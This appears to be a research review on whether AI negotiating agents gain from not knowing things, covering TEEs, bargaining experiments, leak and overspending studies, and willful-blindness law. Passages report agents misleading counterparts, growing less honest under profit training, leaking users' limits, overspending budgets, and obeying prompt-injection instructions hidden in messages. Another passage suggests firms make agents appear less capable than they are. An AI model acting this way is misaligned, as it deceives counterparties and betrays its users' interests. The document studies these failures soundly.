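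For example, suppose an idea is worth $1 million with backing and the inventor could earn $400,000 alone.

| What happens | Inventor | Investor |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor discloses nothing | $400,000 | $0 |
| Inventor discloses everything in ordinary talks, and investor takes it | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Agents reach a deal in the TEE | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| An agent exits, and the program deletes the session | $400,000 | $0 |

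The investor earns $300,000 because it can't keep the idea without paying. A promise not to use the idea would not have the same effect, since breaking it would be worth $1 million to the investor.

The inventor could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that the idea has some property without revealing anything else. Stephenson and colleagues object that the investor may not know which properties to ask about. For example, an investor who wants a forklift might ask for proof that the invention can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, but an elephant would also meet that test. Merely learning that something is possible can also help a competitor.

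The agents don't have to be perfect. Suppose the idea's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the inventor's share is 60%. The investor's agent makes random errors in its offers, and the inventor's agent rejects any offer that is too low, so half the deals fail. Without a budget limit, the investor expects to gain as long as the errors are smaller than 0.4 in either direction. A budget of 0.6 raises that threshold to 0.6 because it prevents the largest overpayments.

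### How valuable a secret can be

Because a single TEE might fail, Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several, each run by a different provider. Any *k* providers can reconstruct the secret together, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. The question is whether *k* providers would gain by conspiring to steal it.

Let *p* be the chance of detecting each provider's breach, and suppose these chances are independent. The conspirators escape only if all *k* breaches go undetected, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Each then gets an equal share of the secret's value, *v*/*k*. Otherwise, each pays a penalty *C*. Stealing doesn't pay if

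(1 − *p*)^*k* · *v*/*k* ≤ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] · *C*.

Solving for *v* gives the largest value that the arrangement can protect:

Φ = *k* · *C* · [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] / (1 − *p*)^*k*.

This is the threshold in the paper, but it doesn't follow from the inequality printed before it. That inequality uses *p*^*k* as the chance of catching the conspirators, which would be right only if they escaped whenever even one breach went unnoticed.

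If the idea is worth more than Φ, the inventor discloses only a part worth Φ. Both sides still do better than with no disclosure, assuming the idea can be divided this way.

Stephenson and colleagues estimate Φ for five providers, any three of which can reconstruct the secret. They assume that each provider would lose $7.5 billion in future business if caught and that the chance of detecting a single breach is 0.5%. They also assume that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to notice, which raises the chance of catching three providers to 4.4%. Under these assumptions, the arrangement can protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion. If the three breaches are independent, as in the formula above, the chance of catching them is 1.5% and the limit falls to about $340 million.

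Both figures depend on the thieves having billions to lose. An employee or intruder who attached a $1,000 device to the right machines would have much less to lose, so the arrangement might protect only far less valuable secrets.

### Do AI agents respond to the proof?

An inventor's agent also has to be willing to disclose the idea. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested this with ten language models released by early 2026. Each model represented an inventor and answered a buyer's request for technical details. Another model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The test covered ten inventions and repeated each case five times, for a total of 2,000 runs.

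| What the model learned about its setting | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE, and messages may leak | 0.303 |
| It is in a TEE, with no proof | 0.445 |
| It is in a TEE, and an attestation check passes | 0.468 |
| It is in a TEE, but an attestation check fails | 0.091 |

The models disclosed more when they were told, without proof, that they had a TEE. Adding proof made little difference on average, but the effect varied widely between models. When the check passed, Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.75 to 0.22. GPT-5.2 already disclosed nearly everything with the claim alone. When the check failed, all ten models disclosed less than when they were told they had no TEE.

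The models never ran in a real TEE, and the researchers wrote the attestation results themselves as text. Bottazzi and Park argue that this doesn't undermine the experiment, because a model receives only text either way. For the same reason, a dishonest operator could fool a model with a fake result. Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of trust, since a model might accept the proof and still withhold information to protect its bargaining position.

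An inventor may not need to leave this judgment to the model. Ordinary software can verify the attestation before it sends the idea to the TEE, and the inventor can then instruct the agent to disclose it. The agent must still use the protection well. In an earlier trial by Bottazzi and Park, language models playing the board game Diplomacy could negotiate in secret, with nothing revealed unless they reached a pact. They exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances than models negotiating in the usual way.

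## How do language-model agents bargain when they know less?

Proving ignorance is worthwhile only if it gets the agent a better deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle with and without knowing the other side's reservation price. In all five models, the side that didn't know that price took more of the surplus.

### The less informed side gets more

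A buyer and a seller, both run by the same model, bargained over one of ten cheap goods, such as a loaf of bread or a kilogram of rice. In each round, each sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If six rounds passed without a deal, both got nothing.

For rice, the researchers drew the seller's reservation price at random from between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's from between $2.10 and $3.00, so a profitable deal was always possible. An informed agent saw the other's exact reservation price, while an uninformed one saw only the range. Each model played 80 negotiations under each of four conditions. The table shows each side's average share of the surplus, buyer first, counting failed negotiations as zero.

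| Model | Both know | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.519, 0.481 | 0.701, 0.287 | 0.318, 0.682 | 0.527, 0.473 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.564, 0.436 | 0.694, 0.281 | 0.351, 0.636 | 0.517, 0.458 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.533, 0.455 | 0.661, 0.327 | 0.369, 0.618 | 0.490, 0.510 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.501, 0.499 | 0.592, 0.408 | 0.334, 0.666 | 0.440, 0.560 |
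| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.561, 0.426 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.345, 0.643 | 0.404, 0.596 |

In the standard economic models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite, the informed side instead captures most of the surplus, though those models use somewhat different rules.

### Bold openings and soft replies

The offers explain much of the result. The next table, calculated from averages across the five models, shows the share of the surplus that each offer would have given the agent making it. A figure above 1 means the other side would have lost money by accepting.

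| Agent | Opening offer | Last offer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, when both know | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Buyer, when only the seller knows | 1.29 | 0.64 |
| Buyer, when only the buyer knows | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Seller, when both know | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Seller, when only the buyer knows | 1.46 | 0.63 |
| Seller, when only the seller knows | 0.82 | 0.32 |

Suppose the rice is worth $2.50 to the buyer and the seller would accept $1.80. An uninformed buyer typically opens about a fifth of the way up the seller's range, at around $1.38, which this seller would refuse. A buyer who knows the seller's limit opens at about $1.94. The uninformed buyer then raises its offer by more than the informed buyer does, but it started so low that it still pays less. About two-thirds of uninformed agents' opening offers were beyond the other side's limit, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew each other's limits.

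Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to Schelling's point that weakness can be a strength in bargaining, because ignorance acts like a commitment to a tough position. The comparison is loose because Schelling's buyer couldn't back down without losing his bet, whereas the uninformed agents backed down further than anyone else. An informed opponent could have held firm and waited for them to concede.

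Informed agents did try to use their position. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated their honesty about their own limits on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true, and the averages were between 1.0 and 1.3. One seller who would have accepted $1.29 for rice presented $1.95 as a fair price. But the misleading messages didn't make up for soft offers.

The researchers also ran GPT-5.2 without messages, so that each side saw only the other's prices. When only the seller knew, the price had favored the uninformed buyer, falling below an even split by 18% of the surplus. Without messages, this gap shrank to 10%. When only the buyer knew, removing the messages made no significant difference. Persuasion therefore mattered when only the seller knew, but the offers produced most of the effect.

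### If each side could choose whether to know

These results can serve as payoffs in a game where the buyer and the seller each decide whether to learn the other's reservation price, though the paper doesn't use them this way. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the payoffs are as follows, with the buyer's share first:

| | Seller knows | Seller does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer knows | 0.519, 0.481 | 0.318, 0.682 |
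| Buyer does not know | 0.701, 0.287 | 0.527, 0.473 |

The buyer and the seller each do better not knowing, whatever the other chooses. But if both choose ignorance, they do almost exactly as well as if both had known. Nearly every negotiation ends in a deal, so one side can gain only what the other loses.

The same calculation for all five models gives the following changes in surplus share.

| Model | Buyer's gain from ignorance if seller knows / does not | Seller's gain from ignorance if buyer knows / does not | Buyer's and seller's gains if neither knows instead of both |
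|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 / 0.21 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.01, −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.18 | −0.05, 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.18 | −0.04, 0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.15 | −0.06, 0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.18 | −0.16, 0.17 |

In all five models, each side does better by choosing ignorance, although the smallest gain for Qwen3.5-9B's buyer could easily be due to chance. But in four of the models, the buyer does worse when both sides are ignorant than when both are informed. Becoming informed on its own wouldn't help the buyer, because it does even worse when it is informed and the seller is ignorant.

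Choosing ignorance becomes wasteful if agents must give up part of the surplus to prove it. Each Sonnet 4.6 agent would be willing to give up as much as 18% of the surplus for hardware that proved its ignorance, but if both did, neither would gain from it.

### Did it matter that the other side knew?

In the procurement game, the small company gained only because its rival knew it hadn't read the report. The prompts used by Miceli-Barone and colleagues also told each informed agent that the other side knew only a range, but this seems to have had little effect. Both sides made their first offers at the same time, so an informed agent's opening could not be a reaction to the other's toughness. Compared with games where both sides knew, the informed agents' openings were softer by only 6–8% of the surplus, while the uninformed agents' were bolder by 41–58%. Most of the informed side's softening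 came later, after it had seen the other's offers.

The uninformed side might therefore have gained nearly as much if its ignorance had been secret, though the experiment didn't test this. If so, the informed models did worse more because they used their information poorly than because of the other side's strategic ignorance. An informed agent can open with the same extreme price as an uninformed one, and instructing it to do so may be easier than proving that it doesn't know something.

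Several features of the experiment also make the choose-to-know game a rough guide:

- The prompts didn't tell an uninformed agent that the other side knew its limit. An agent that had openly chosen ignorance might realize this and open less boldly.
- The researchers imposed the ignorance. People in the Cologne experiment were less forgiving of proposers who had chosen it, and nobody in this experiment had that choice.
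- A profitable deal always existed, and the price ranges made this clear even to uninformed agents. An extreme opening therefore carried little risk, and at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal under every condition.
- Each model played against itself, so a model that gives way easily always met an opponent that did too.

The pattern may also depend on the model. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model the researchers used for training, didn't show it. Its sellers got more than half the surplus in completed deals under all four conditions, and its buyers paid more when only the seller knew than when both did.

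The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for its own profit. Informed buyers learned to push the price down by about 45% of the surplus, and informed sellers learned to push it up by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. They also became less honest. Under one method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. Against trained opponents, an untrained agent got less than half of the surplus in completed deals, whether or not it knew its opponent's limit. Ignorance may therefore do little to protect an agent from opponents trained for profit.

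### Knowing what the other side wants

An opponent's priorities can be worth knowing, as well as its reservation price. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including the price, delivery date and warranty. Informed agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities and were told to use it for their own benefit. A good negotiator would concede terms it cared little about and demand something valuable in return.

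The table gives average payoffs from 100 negotiations per condition, with the buyer's payoff first. An agent's worst acceptable deal counts as 0 and its ideal deal as 1.

| Who knows the other's priorities | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650, 0.446 | 0.640, 0.411 |
| Only the buyer | 0.666, 0.440 | 0.627, 0.448 |
| Only the seller | 0.719, 0.402 | 0.710, 0.395 |
| Both | 0.729, 0.419 | 0.681, 0.440 |

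Telling only the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's payoff by 0.07 in both models but did not raise the seller's. The informed agents had understood the information, since halfway through the talks their written reasoning identified the other side's priorities with roughly 70% accuracy. But sellers used it to accommodate buyers and got little in return. Making the agents write down before each offer what they would give and what they would ask for didn't solve the problem.

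If each side could choose whether to know, both models' sellers and DeepSeek-R1's buyers would do slightly better by staying ignorant, while Qwen3-235B's buyers would do slightly better by knowing. All of these differences could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that an agent's knowledge helped its opponent. The prompts may have contributed, since they also stressed the importance of reaching a deal.

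The evidence on whether models can exploit what they know is mixed. Cosentino and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues in which models exploited an information advantage when bargaining over price alone. But *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), which is mainly about models as neutral go-betweens, cites evidence that models bargaining with people tend to concede where a person would hold out.

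### Tough openings without an information gap

In the car negotiations, the final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. This supports the idea that ignorance helped the uninformed agents in the haggling experiment only because it led them to make bold opening offers.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five models, in which neither side knew the other's reservation price. When selling, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller. It also closed the most deals and took 77% of the surplus in them, more than any other seller. All the agents were equally ignorant, so ignorance can't explain why o3 did better. Its high opening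 may not fully explain it either, because o3 differs from the other models in many ways.

In a third of these negotiations, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so any deal would make at least one side lose money. A tough opponent could still lead an agent to accept a loss. When selling to o3, GPT-4.1 accepted a price below its own limit in 11.5% of these cases. The agents also sometimes missed profitable deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least successful buyer, closed only 86% of the negotiations where a profitable deal was possible.

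Bergemann and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models, first to imitate transcripts of another model's negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in most cases, but they often closed fewer deals. Against GPT-4.1, the larger model's success rate as a seller fell from 97% to 49%. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes. It rewarded a model for its share of the surplus in a deal, but gave zero reward both for walking away and for accepting a loss, so the model learned to close deals.

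Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, but their models became tougher bargainers, possibly because they trained against a copy of Qwen3-8B without this training, which may concede more easily than GPT-4.1. How well an agent exploits what it knows may therefore depend as much on its training as on its general ability.

### Newer models and different rules

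In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Their results suggest that whether ignorance helps depends largely on the rules of the negotiation.

In the shortest version of one turn-based game between a buyer and a seller, the first agent names a price and the second accepts or refuses it. The researchers compared talks in which only the seller knew both sides' price limits with talks in which both sides knew only that a profitable deal existed. When the seller went first, knowing both limits raised its earnings in all ten models. When the buyer went first, the seller's earnings stayed the same or fell in nine of the ten.

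A seller who goes first can use the buyer's limit to set the price. A seller who goes second only has to compare the offer with its own cost, so knowing the buyer's limit doesn't help. In longer talks, the results varied more between models. The haggling experiment had no first mover, which may be one reason its results differed.

Delay also wasted surplus in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), which used nine models to study supply contracts between an informed buyer and an uninformed seller. The agents took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and lost 21–34% of the possible surplus as a result. In the haggling experiment, delay carried no penalty until the sixth round, so an agent could safely open with a hopeless offer. Liang and Xu also found that the company behind a model was a more reliable predictor of which side would gain than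 the model's capability ranking. This is another reason not to generalize from experiments in which a model bargains with itself.

Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. Everyone knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In some auctions, the researchers gave the exact figures to only one side and told both sides who had them. The informed side's share of the gains rose in all four models, so the uninformed side did worse even though its opponents knew it was uninformed.

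Giving everyone the exact figures often made trade less efficient. Total gains fell for nine of the ten models, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 95% to 64% of the maximum. Sellers asked for more, most buyers offered less, and with only one round nobody could make a concession, so profitable trades failed. Each side may therefore want the exact figures for itself, even though both could earn more if neither had them.

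## What would be gained and lost by building AI agents to limit what they learn?

Developers can limit what a negotiating agent learns by leaving the user's price limit out of its instructions, stopping it from researching the other side, or blocking some of the messages it receives. They can also let both sides confide in a neutral system that suggests a better deal without passing on their secrets.

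| Design | What it hides, and from whom | Who can check | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that doesn't know its user's limit | The user's reservation price, from the agent | The user, but usually not the other side | The agent can't give the limit away |
| Agent that can't research the other side | Facts about the other side, from the agent | The other side, if it can inspect the agent's tools and rule out tips from the user | The other side has less to fear from dealing with it |
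| Agent that refuses certain messages | Threats, instructions or sales talk, from the agent | The other side can see that a message came back, but not whether the user read a copy | Threats and manipulation don't reach the agent |
| Neutral system | Each side's private interests, from the other side | Neither side, unless it can inspect the program | Better terms without exposing secrets |

### Keeping the limit from the agent

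Many AI agents reveal information they should keep private. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 language models as negotiators for consumers in matters such as refunds, bills and second-hand sales. Depending on the model, they revealed the user's reservation price in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Liu measured the effect of a leak with a simple rule-based agent, which captured 70% of the available surplus on average but none when it added one sentence stating its limit. The opponent was a program that always exploited such a leak, and Liu notes that today's language models often fail to do so.

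Telling an agent to keep information private doesn't reliably prevent leaks. *MAGPIE* (2025) found that agents leaked private facts even when their instructions listed what to protect and threatened penalties. Training may work better. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), a model playing the opponent reads the agent's replies and identifies any private information it could recover from them.

Withholding the owner's limit from an agent can also spare it from having to mislead anyone. In one test from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent selling a Honda Civic for $15,000 knows that the owner would take $12,000, but it must not reveal this or even that a minimum exists. When the buyer asks for the lowest price the owner would accept, the agent has to dodge the question or lie. An agent that knew only the asking price could truthfully say that it didn't know.

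An agent still needs a way to tell which offers to accept, so the user might give it a stricter limit than the real one. Suppose a user would pay up to $1,000 for a laptop, and the seller's lowest price is equally likely to be anywhere from $500 to $1,000. If the agent keeps its limit secret, it and the seller settle halfway between that limit and the seller's lowest price, but if the agent reveals its limit, the seller insists on that amount.

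| Limit the agent knows | Chance of a deal | User's average gain if the agent keeps the limit secret | User's average gain if it reveals the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100% | $125 | $0 |
| $800 | 60% | $165 | $120 |
| $600 | 20% | $85 | $80 |

A limit of $800 is better for the user than the real limit even if the agent never leaks what it knows, because it works like the limited authority of Schelling's negotiators. But with the $800 limit, four in ten deals fail, and the user and the seller together gain $210 on average instead of $250. The user could save those deals by letting the agent ask for permission to pay more, but a seller who knew this would wait for it to ask.

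### Staying within a budget

An agent might spend too much whether or not it knows its user's limit. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent bargained the price down to $900 and accepted, $400 over the buyer's budget.

The example comes from *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which nine models bargained over electronics, vehicles and real estate. The rate of over-budget purchases ranged from 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.8% for a small Qwen model. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more careful. Buyers with weak agents also paid up to 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's, and sellers with weak agents earned up to 14% less.

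No agent went over budget when the budget was at least the retail price, but some agents with larger budgets paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked for the budget early on and the agent revealed it. Agents with the largest budgets also won discounts nearly 9 percentage points smaller than those with the smallest budgets. Part of that gap is probably unavoidable, because a buyer with very little money can only buy at a steep discount.

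A payment system that blocks any purchase above $500 would enforce that budget whether or not the agent knew it. An agent that didn't know the budget would waste some time on deals that the system then blocked, but it couldn't overspend or tell the seller what the budget was.

### Blocking research and messages

An agent that can't look up the other side's finances or past deals may be a safer partner. The other side can invest or disclose more if it believes the agent won't learn enough to exploit it. Sealed hardware could show the other side which tools the agent has, though the user might still give the agent information. Less informed models also got better prices in haggling experiments, though mainly because they made bolder opening offers.

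Refusing messages protects an agent from threats, much as being out of the mail's reach protects a person. It also protects against prompt injection, where an opponent hides instructions to the agent in an ordinary message. In Liu's tests, the hidden instructions told the agent to disclose identity details or accept an offer. Models obeyed in 5% to 57% of the negotiations where they received one. An agent that accepts only a price and a delivery date, each in a fixed field, would never read the hidden instruction.

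It would also never read a recall warning or an offer to include free repairs. If two agents both make fixed demands and refuse to hear each other's, they may fail to reach a deal, like two drivers in Chicken who crash because neither swerves.

### A neutral system that hears both sides

An information fiduciary is a third party that hears both sides' secrets and has a duty not to use them against either. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, by Russell Yang and Julian Nyarko, reports an experiment in which 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In the scenario, the seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business.

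In the control group, the pair's agreement was final. In the other group, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and drafted a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both accepted it.

Both members accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). Participants in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 in the control group. They also rated it fairer, at 5.55 compared with 4.84.

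The system kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 proposals. Instead, it added terms about matters such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer, which appeared in every proposal but in only 16% of the same pairs' original agreements.

Waiting until the price was settled probably made people more candid. A buyer who needs the domain for a product launch will hide the deadline while the seller can still use it to demand a higher price. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can safely reveal it, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko cite an earlier experiment in which suppliers knew which project location a buyer valued most. 42% of bidders recommended that location when asked before an auction, and 94% of winners recommended it when asked afterwards.

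The experiment used only one scenario, with low stakes, and measured satisfaction, not money. The control group had no interview, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention. The instructions also told participants that they weren't competing with each other for bonuses, which may have made them more open than real negotiators would be.

A fiduciary that doesn't change the price can't replace ignorance as a way to get a better one. It also can't help a factory that never invests because it fears what its supplier will charge. Users also have to trust whoever runs the system, because a company that heard both sides' secrets could profit from them. Even an honest proposal can reveal private information, since a clause about fast payment suggests that someone is in a hurry. This does little harm once the price is fixed, but it could matter the next time the two sides negotiate.

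### Nothing to leak

An agent may also be better off not knowing a fact that others could get from it. *Strategic Information Asceticism* lists monitoring, leaks and compulsory disclosure as ways for others to obtain information once it exists. An AI agent is exposed to all three, since an intruder may read its memory, an opponent may trick it into revealing what it knows, and a court may order its owner to hand over the logs.

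An agent can reveal a secret through its behavior even if it never states it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes an agent that negotiates a health insurance premium for a user with a secret budget of $3,000. A cryptographic proof keeps the insurer from learning the number directly, but the insurer can infer it from the pattern of the agent's offers. The paper proposes randomizing the offers so that similar budgets produce similar patterns. An agent that never received the budget couldn't reveal it, even without randomized offers.

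Having less information usually leads to worse work. According to *Strategic Information Asceticism*, OpenAI released ChatGPT suddenly, without more extensive testing, to avoid alerting competitors, and quality suffered, as it had with Apple's first iPhone.

The legal essay *The Shaping of Information Flow in Law and Life* (Allenbach and Zeckhauser, 2026) describes a start-up that could run a pilot project to learn how attractive a market is before bidding for a city contract. Without the pilot, the start-up expects a payoff of 125. With it, the start-up expects 128.9 (given as 128 in the essay) if the results stay private, but only 112 if a public-records law lets a competitor see them. It should therefore run the pilot only if the chance of keeping the results private is at least 77%. Below that threshold, a law meant to make government more open would lead the firm to skip the pilot and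 learn less.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's memory. Records of past negotiations help an agent avoid repeating mistakes, but they are worth keeping only if the risk of losing control of them is small enough.

### Not seeing who gets hurt

An agent built to ignore certain facts may also miss harm to people outside the deal. Even people who care about others consider them less when they can avoid learning about the harm.

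The classic evidence is a 2007 experiment by Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*; the figures here come from *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*. Participants chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for someone else, and $5 for each. When they could see both payoffs, 26% chose the $6. In another version, they saw only their own payoff but could reveal the other person's at no cost. Only 56% revealed it, and 63% of all participants chose the larger payoff for themselves. Kuang and colleagues conclude that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

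Later research found a smaller effect. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. On average, 40% avoided the information, and altruistic behavior was 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it.

People sometimes choose ignorance for reasons other than selfishness. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) also had people divide money between two charities, so they had nothing to gain themselves. About 20% left a payoff hidden, compared with 23% when their own money was at stake. Some people seem to leave payoffs hidden to avoid a difficult choice, and others because they aren't paying attention.

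Defaults strongly affect whether people stay ignorant. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, Grossman (2014) found that 45% of participants stayed ignorant of the other person's payoff when they had to click to learn it, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant.

These participants mostly wanted an excuse or to avoid effort, so their ignorance wasn't strategic in the sense used for the procurement game. But the results suggest that if an agent reports only the price it obtained, many users probably won't ask whether the deal hurt anyone. A developer could make the agent report obvious harm to others by default, but the agent can report only what it is able to see.

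### When ignorance counts as knowledge

A firm might keep its agent ignorant so it can later deny responsibility. The US Supreme Court limited this kind of defense in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011).

According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, the French company SEB had a US patent on a deep fryer with a cool exterior. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying American retailers.

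Pentalpha was liable for inducing others to infringe the patent only if it knew of the infringement. The Court held that willful blindness counts as knowledge if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning it. Indifference to a known risk isn't enough. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that how blameworthy it is may depend on a person's reasons for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the ruling may apply to all federal crimes that require knowledge.

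Suppose a retailer strongly suspects that one of its suppliers sells counterfeits, so it cuts off its purchasing agent's access to trademark records. The agent doesn't know whether the goods are fake, but Pentalpha's lawyer didn't know about the patent either, and that didn't protect Pentalpha. A court would probably look at what the retailer believed and why it cut off the agent's access.

Withholding a user's price limit should raise no such problem, because the limit isn't evidence of wrongdoing. A general rule adopted before anyone suspected wrongdoing would probably also be acceptable, though keeping it after repeated warnings would be riskier. It is less clear whose belief would matter if one company built the agent and another used it.

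Other areas of law treat ignorance differently. Allenbach and Zeckhauser distinguish four approaches:

| Legal rule | Does ignorance protect the firm? |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | No. A firm may have to clean up hazardous waste even if it didn't know about it. |
| Negligence | Not if a reasonable firm would have found out. |
| Willful blindness | Not if the firm strongly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. |
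| Actual knowledge only | Yes, even if the ignorance is deliberate. |

In one negligence case, tugboat owners were held liable for cargo lost in a storm because they hadn't equipped their boats with radios. A firm might be similarly liable if its agent buys car parts without access to recall notices.

Deleting information also makes it harder to investigate mistakes. If an agent erases everything it has read, nobody can find out later why it accepted a bad deal or whether it had seen a warning. A secure log that only a court could open would help, but a firm that wants its agent to forget in order to avoid court orders would not want to keep one.

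### Can a capable agent stay ignorant?

Withholding a fact achieves little if the agent can work it out. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating skill, instructs models to infer the other side's reservation price from its offers and language. Yang and Nyarko cite evidence that models can infer the other side's undisclosed priorities.

But inference needs evidence, and a guess is usually less reliable than the fact itself. The procurement game shows how good a guess must be before it matters. Suppose the small company's agent hasn't read the report but can guess which solution the agency needs with probability *r*, and the large company knows this. Against a high bid, investing in the best guess brings the small company an average of 3*r*, while not investing brings 2. Against a low bid, investing brings

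*r* − 2(1 − *r*) = 3*r* − 2,

while not investing brings 0. In both cases, investing is better if *r* is above two-thirds.

| Chance that the agent guesses correctly | Small company invests? | Large company's bid | Small company's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | High | 2 |
| 65% | No | High | 2 |
| 80% | Yes | Low | 0.4 |
| 100%, as if it had read the report | Yes | Low | 1 |

An agent that guesses moderately well is still ignorant enough to get a payoff of 2. One that guesses correctly 80% of the time gets only 0.4, because its rival treats it as informed but it still makes mistakes that lower its payoff. Upgrading to a more capable model could therefore make the company worse off. An agent that guesses correctly more than two-thirds of the time should read the report.

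This also gives firms a reason to make their agents look less capable than they are. If the large company thought the agent was guessing at random, it would bid high, and an agent that was actually right 80% of the time would get 2.4.

### Limiting knowledge or limiting actions

A developer can withhold only some information from an agent. Erdogan and colleagues found that the right amount of information depends on both the task and the model. They had two copies of the same model trade two resources that each copy valued differently. In some trades, each agent knew only which resource the other preferred, while in others it knew the other's exact values.

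With exact values, GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 98% to 91% of the maximum, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72% to 86%. GPT-6 Sol used the extra detail to make more counteroffers that increased its own gain but reduced the total. Exact information also had opposite effects in bargaining over a single good, where Erdogan and colleagues scored an equal split as 1 and no deal as 0. Revealing exact price limits raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 in the longest talks, but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17.

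These results favor limits designed for a single task, such as telling an agent what the other side prefers but not how much it would pay. Developers would have to retest the limits whenever they changed the model. They could also reduce the harm to third parties by having a separate, fully informed program check each deal before it becomes final. That program should only approve or block deals, because if it could suggest better offers, the negotiating agent would no longer be ignorant.

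The alternative is to let the agent learn freely and restrict what it can do. The small company could sign an enforceable contract not to invest, and a shop could commit to a fixed price instead of forgetting its customers. An informed agent could still notice a recall, explain its decisions and find trades that an ignorant one would miss.

Restricting an agent's actions works only if someone can say in advance which ones to rule out. A contract can easily forbid an investment or fix a price, but over months of negotiation an agent might exploit its knowledge of a partner's finances in ways that are hard to list in full. Denying the agent access to the partner's accounts may be simpler, provided the partner can verify that it has no access and the agent can't work out the figures from their dealings.
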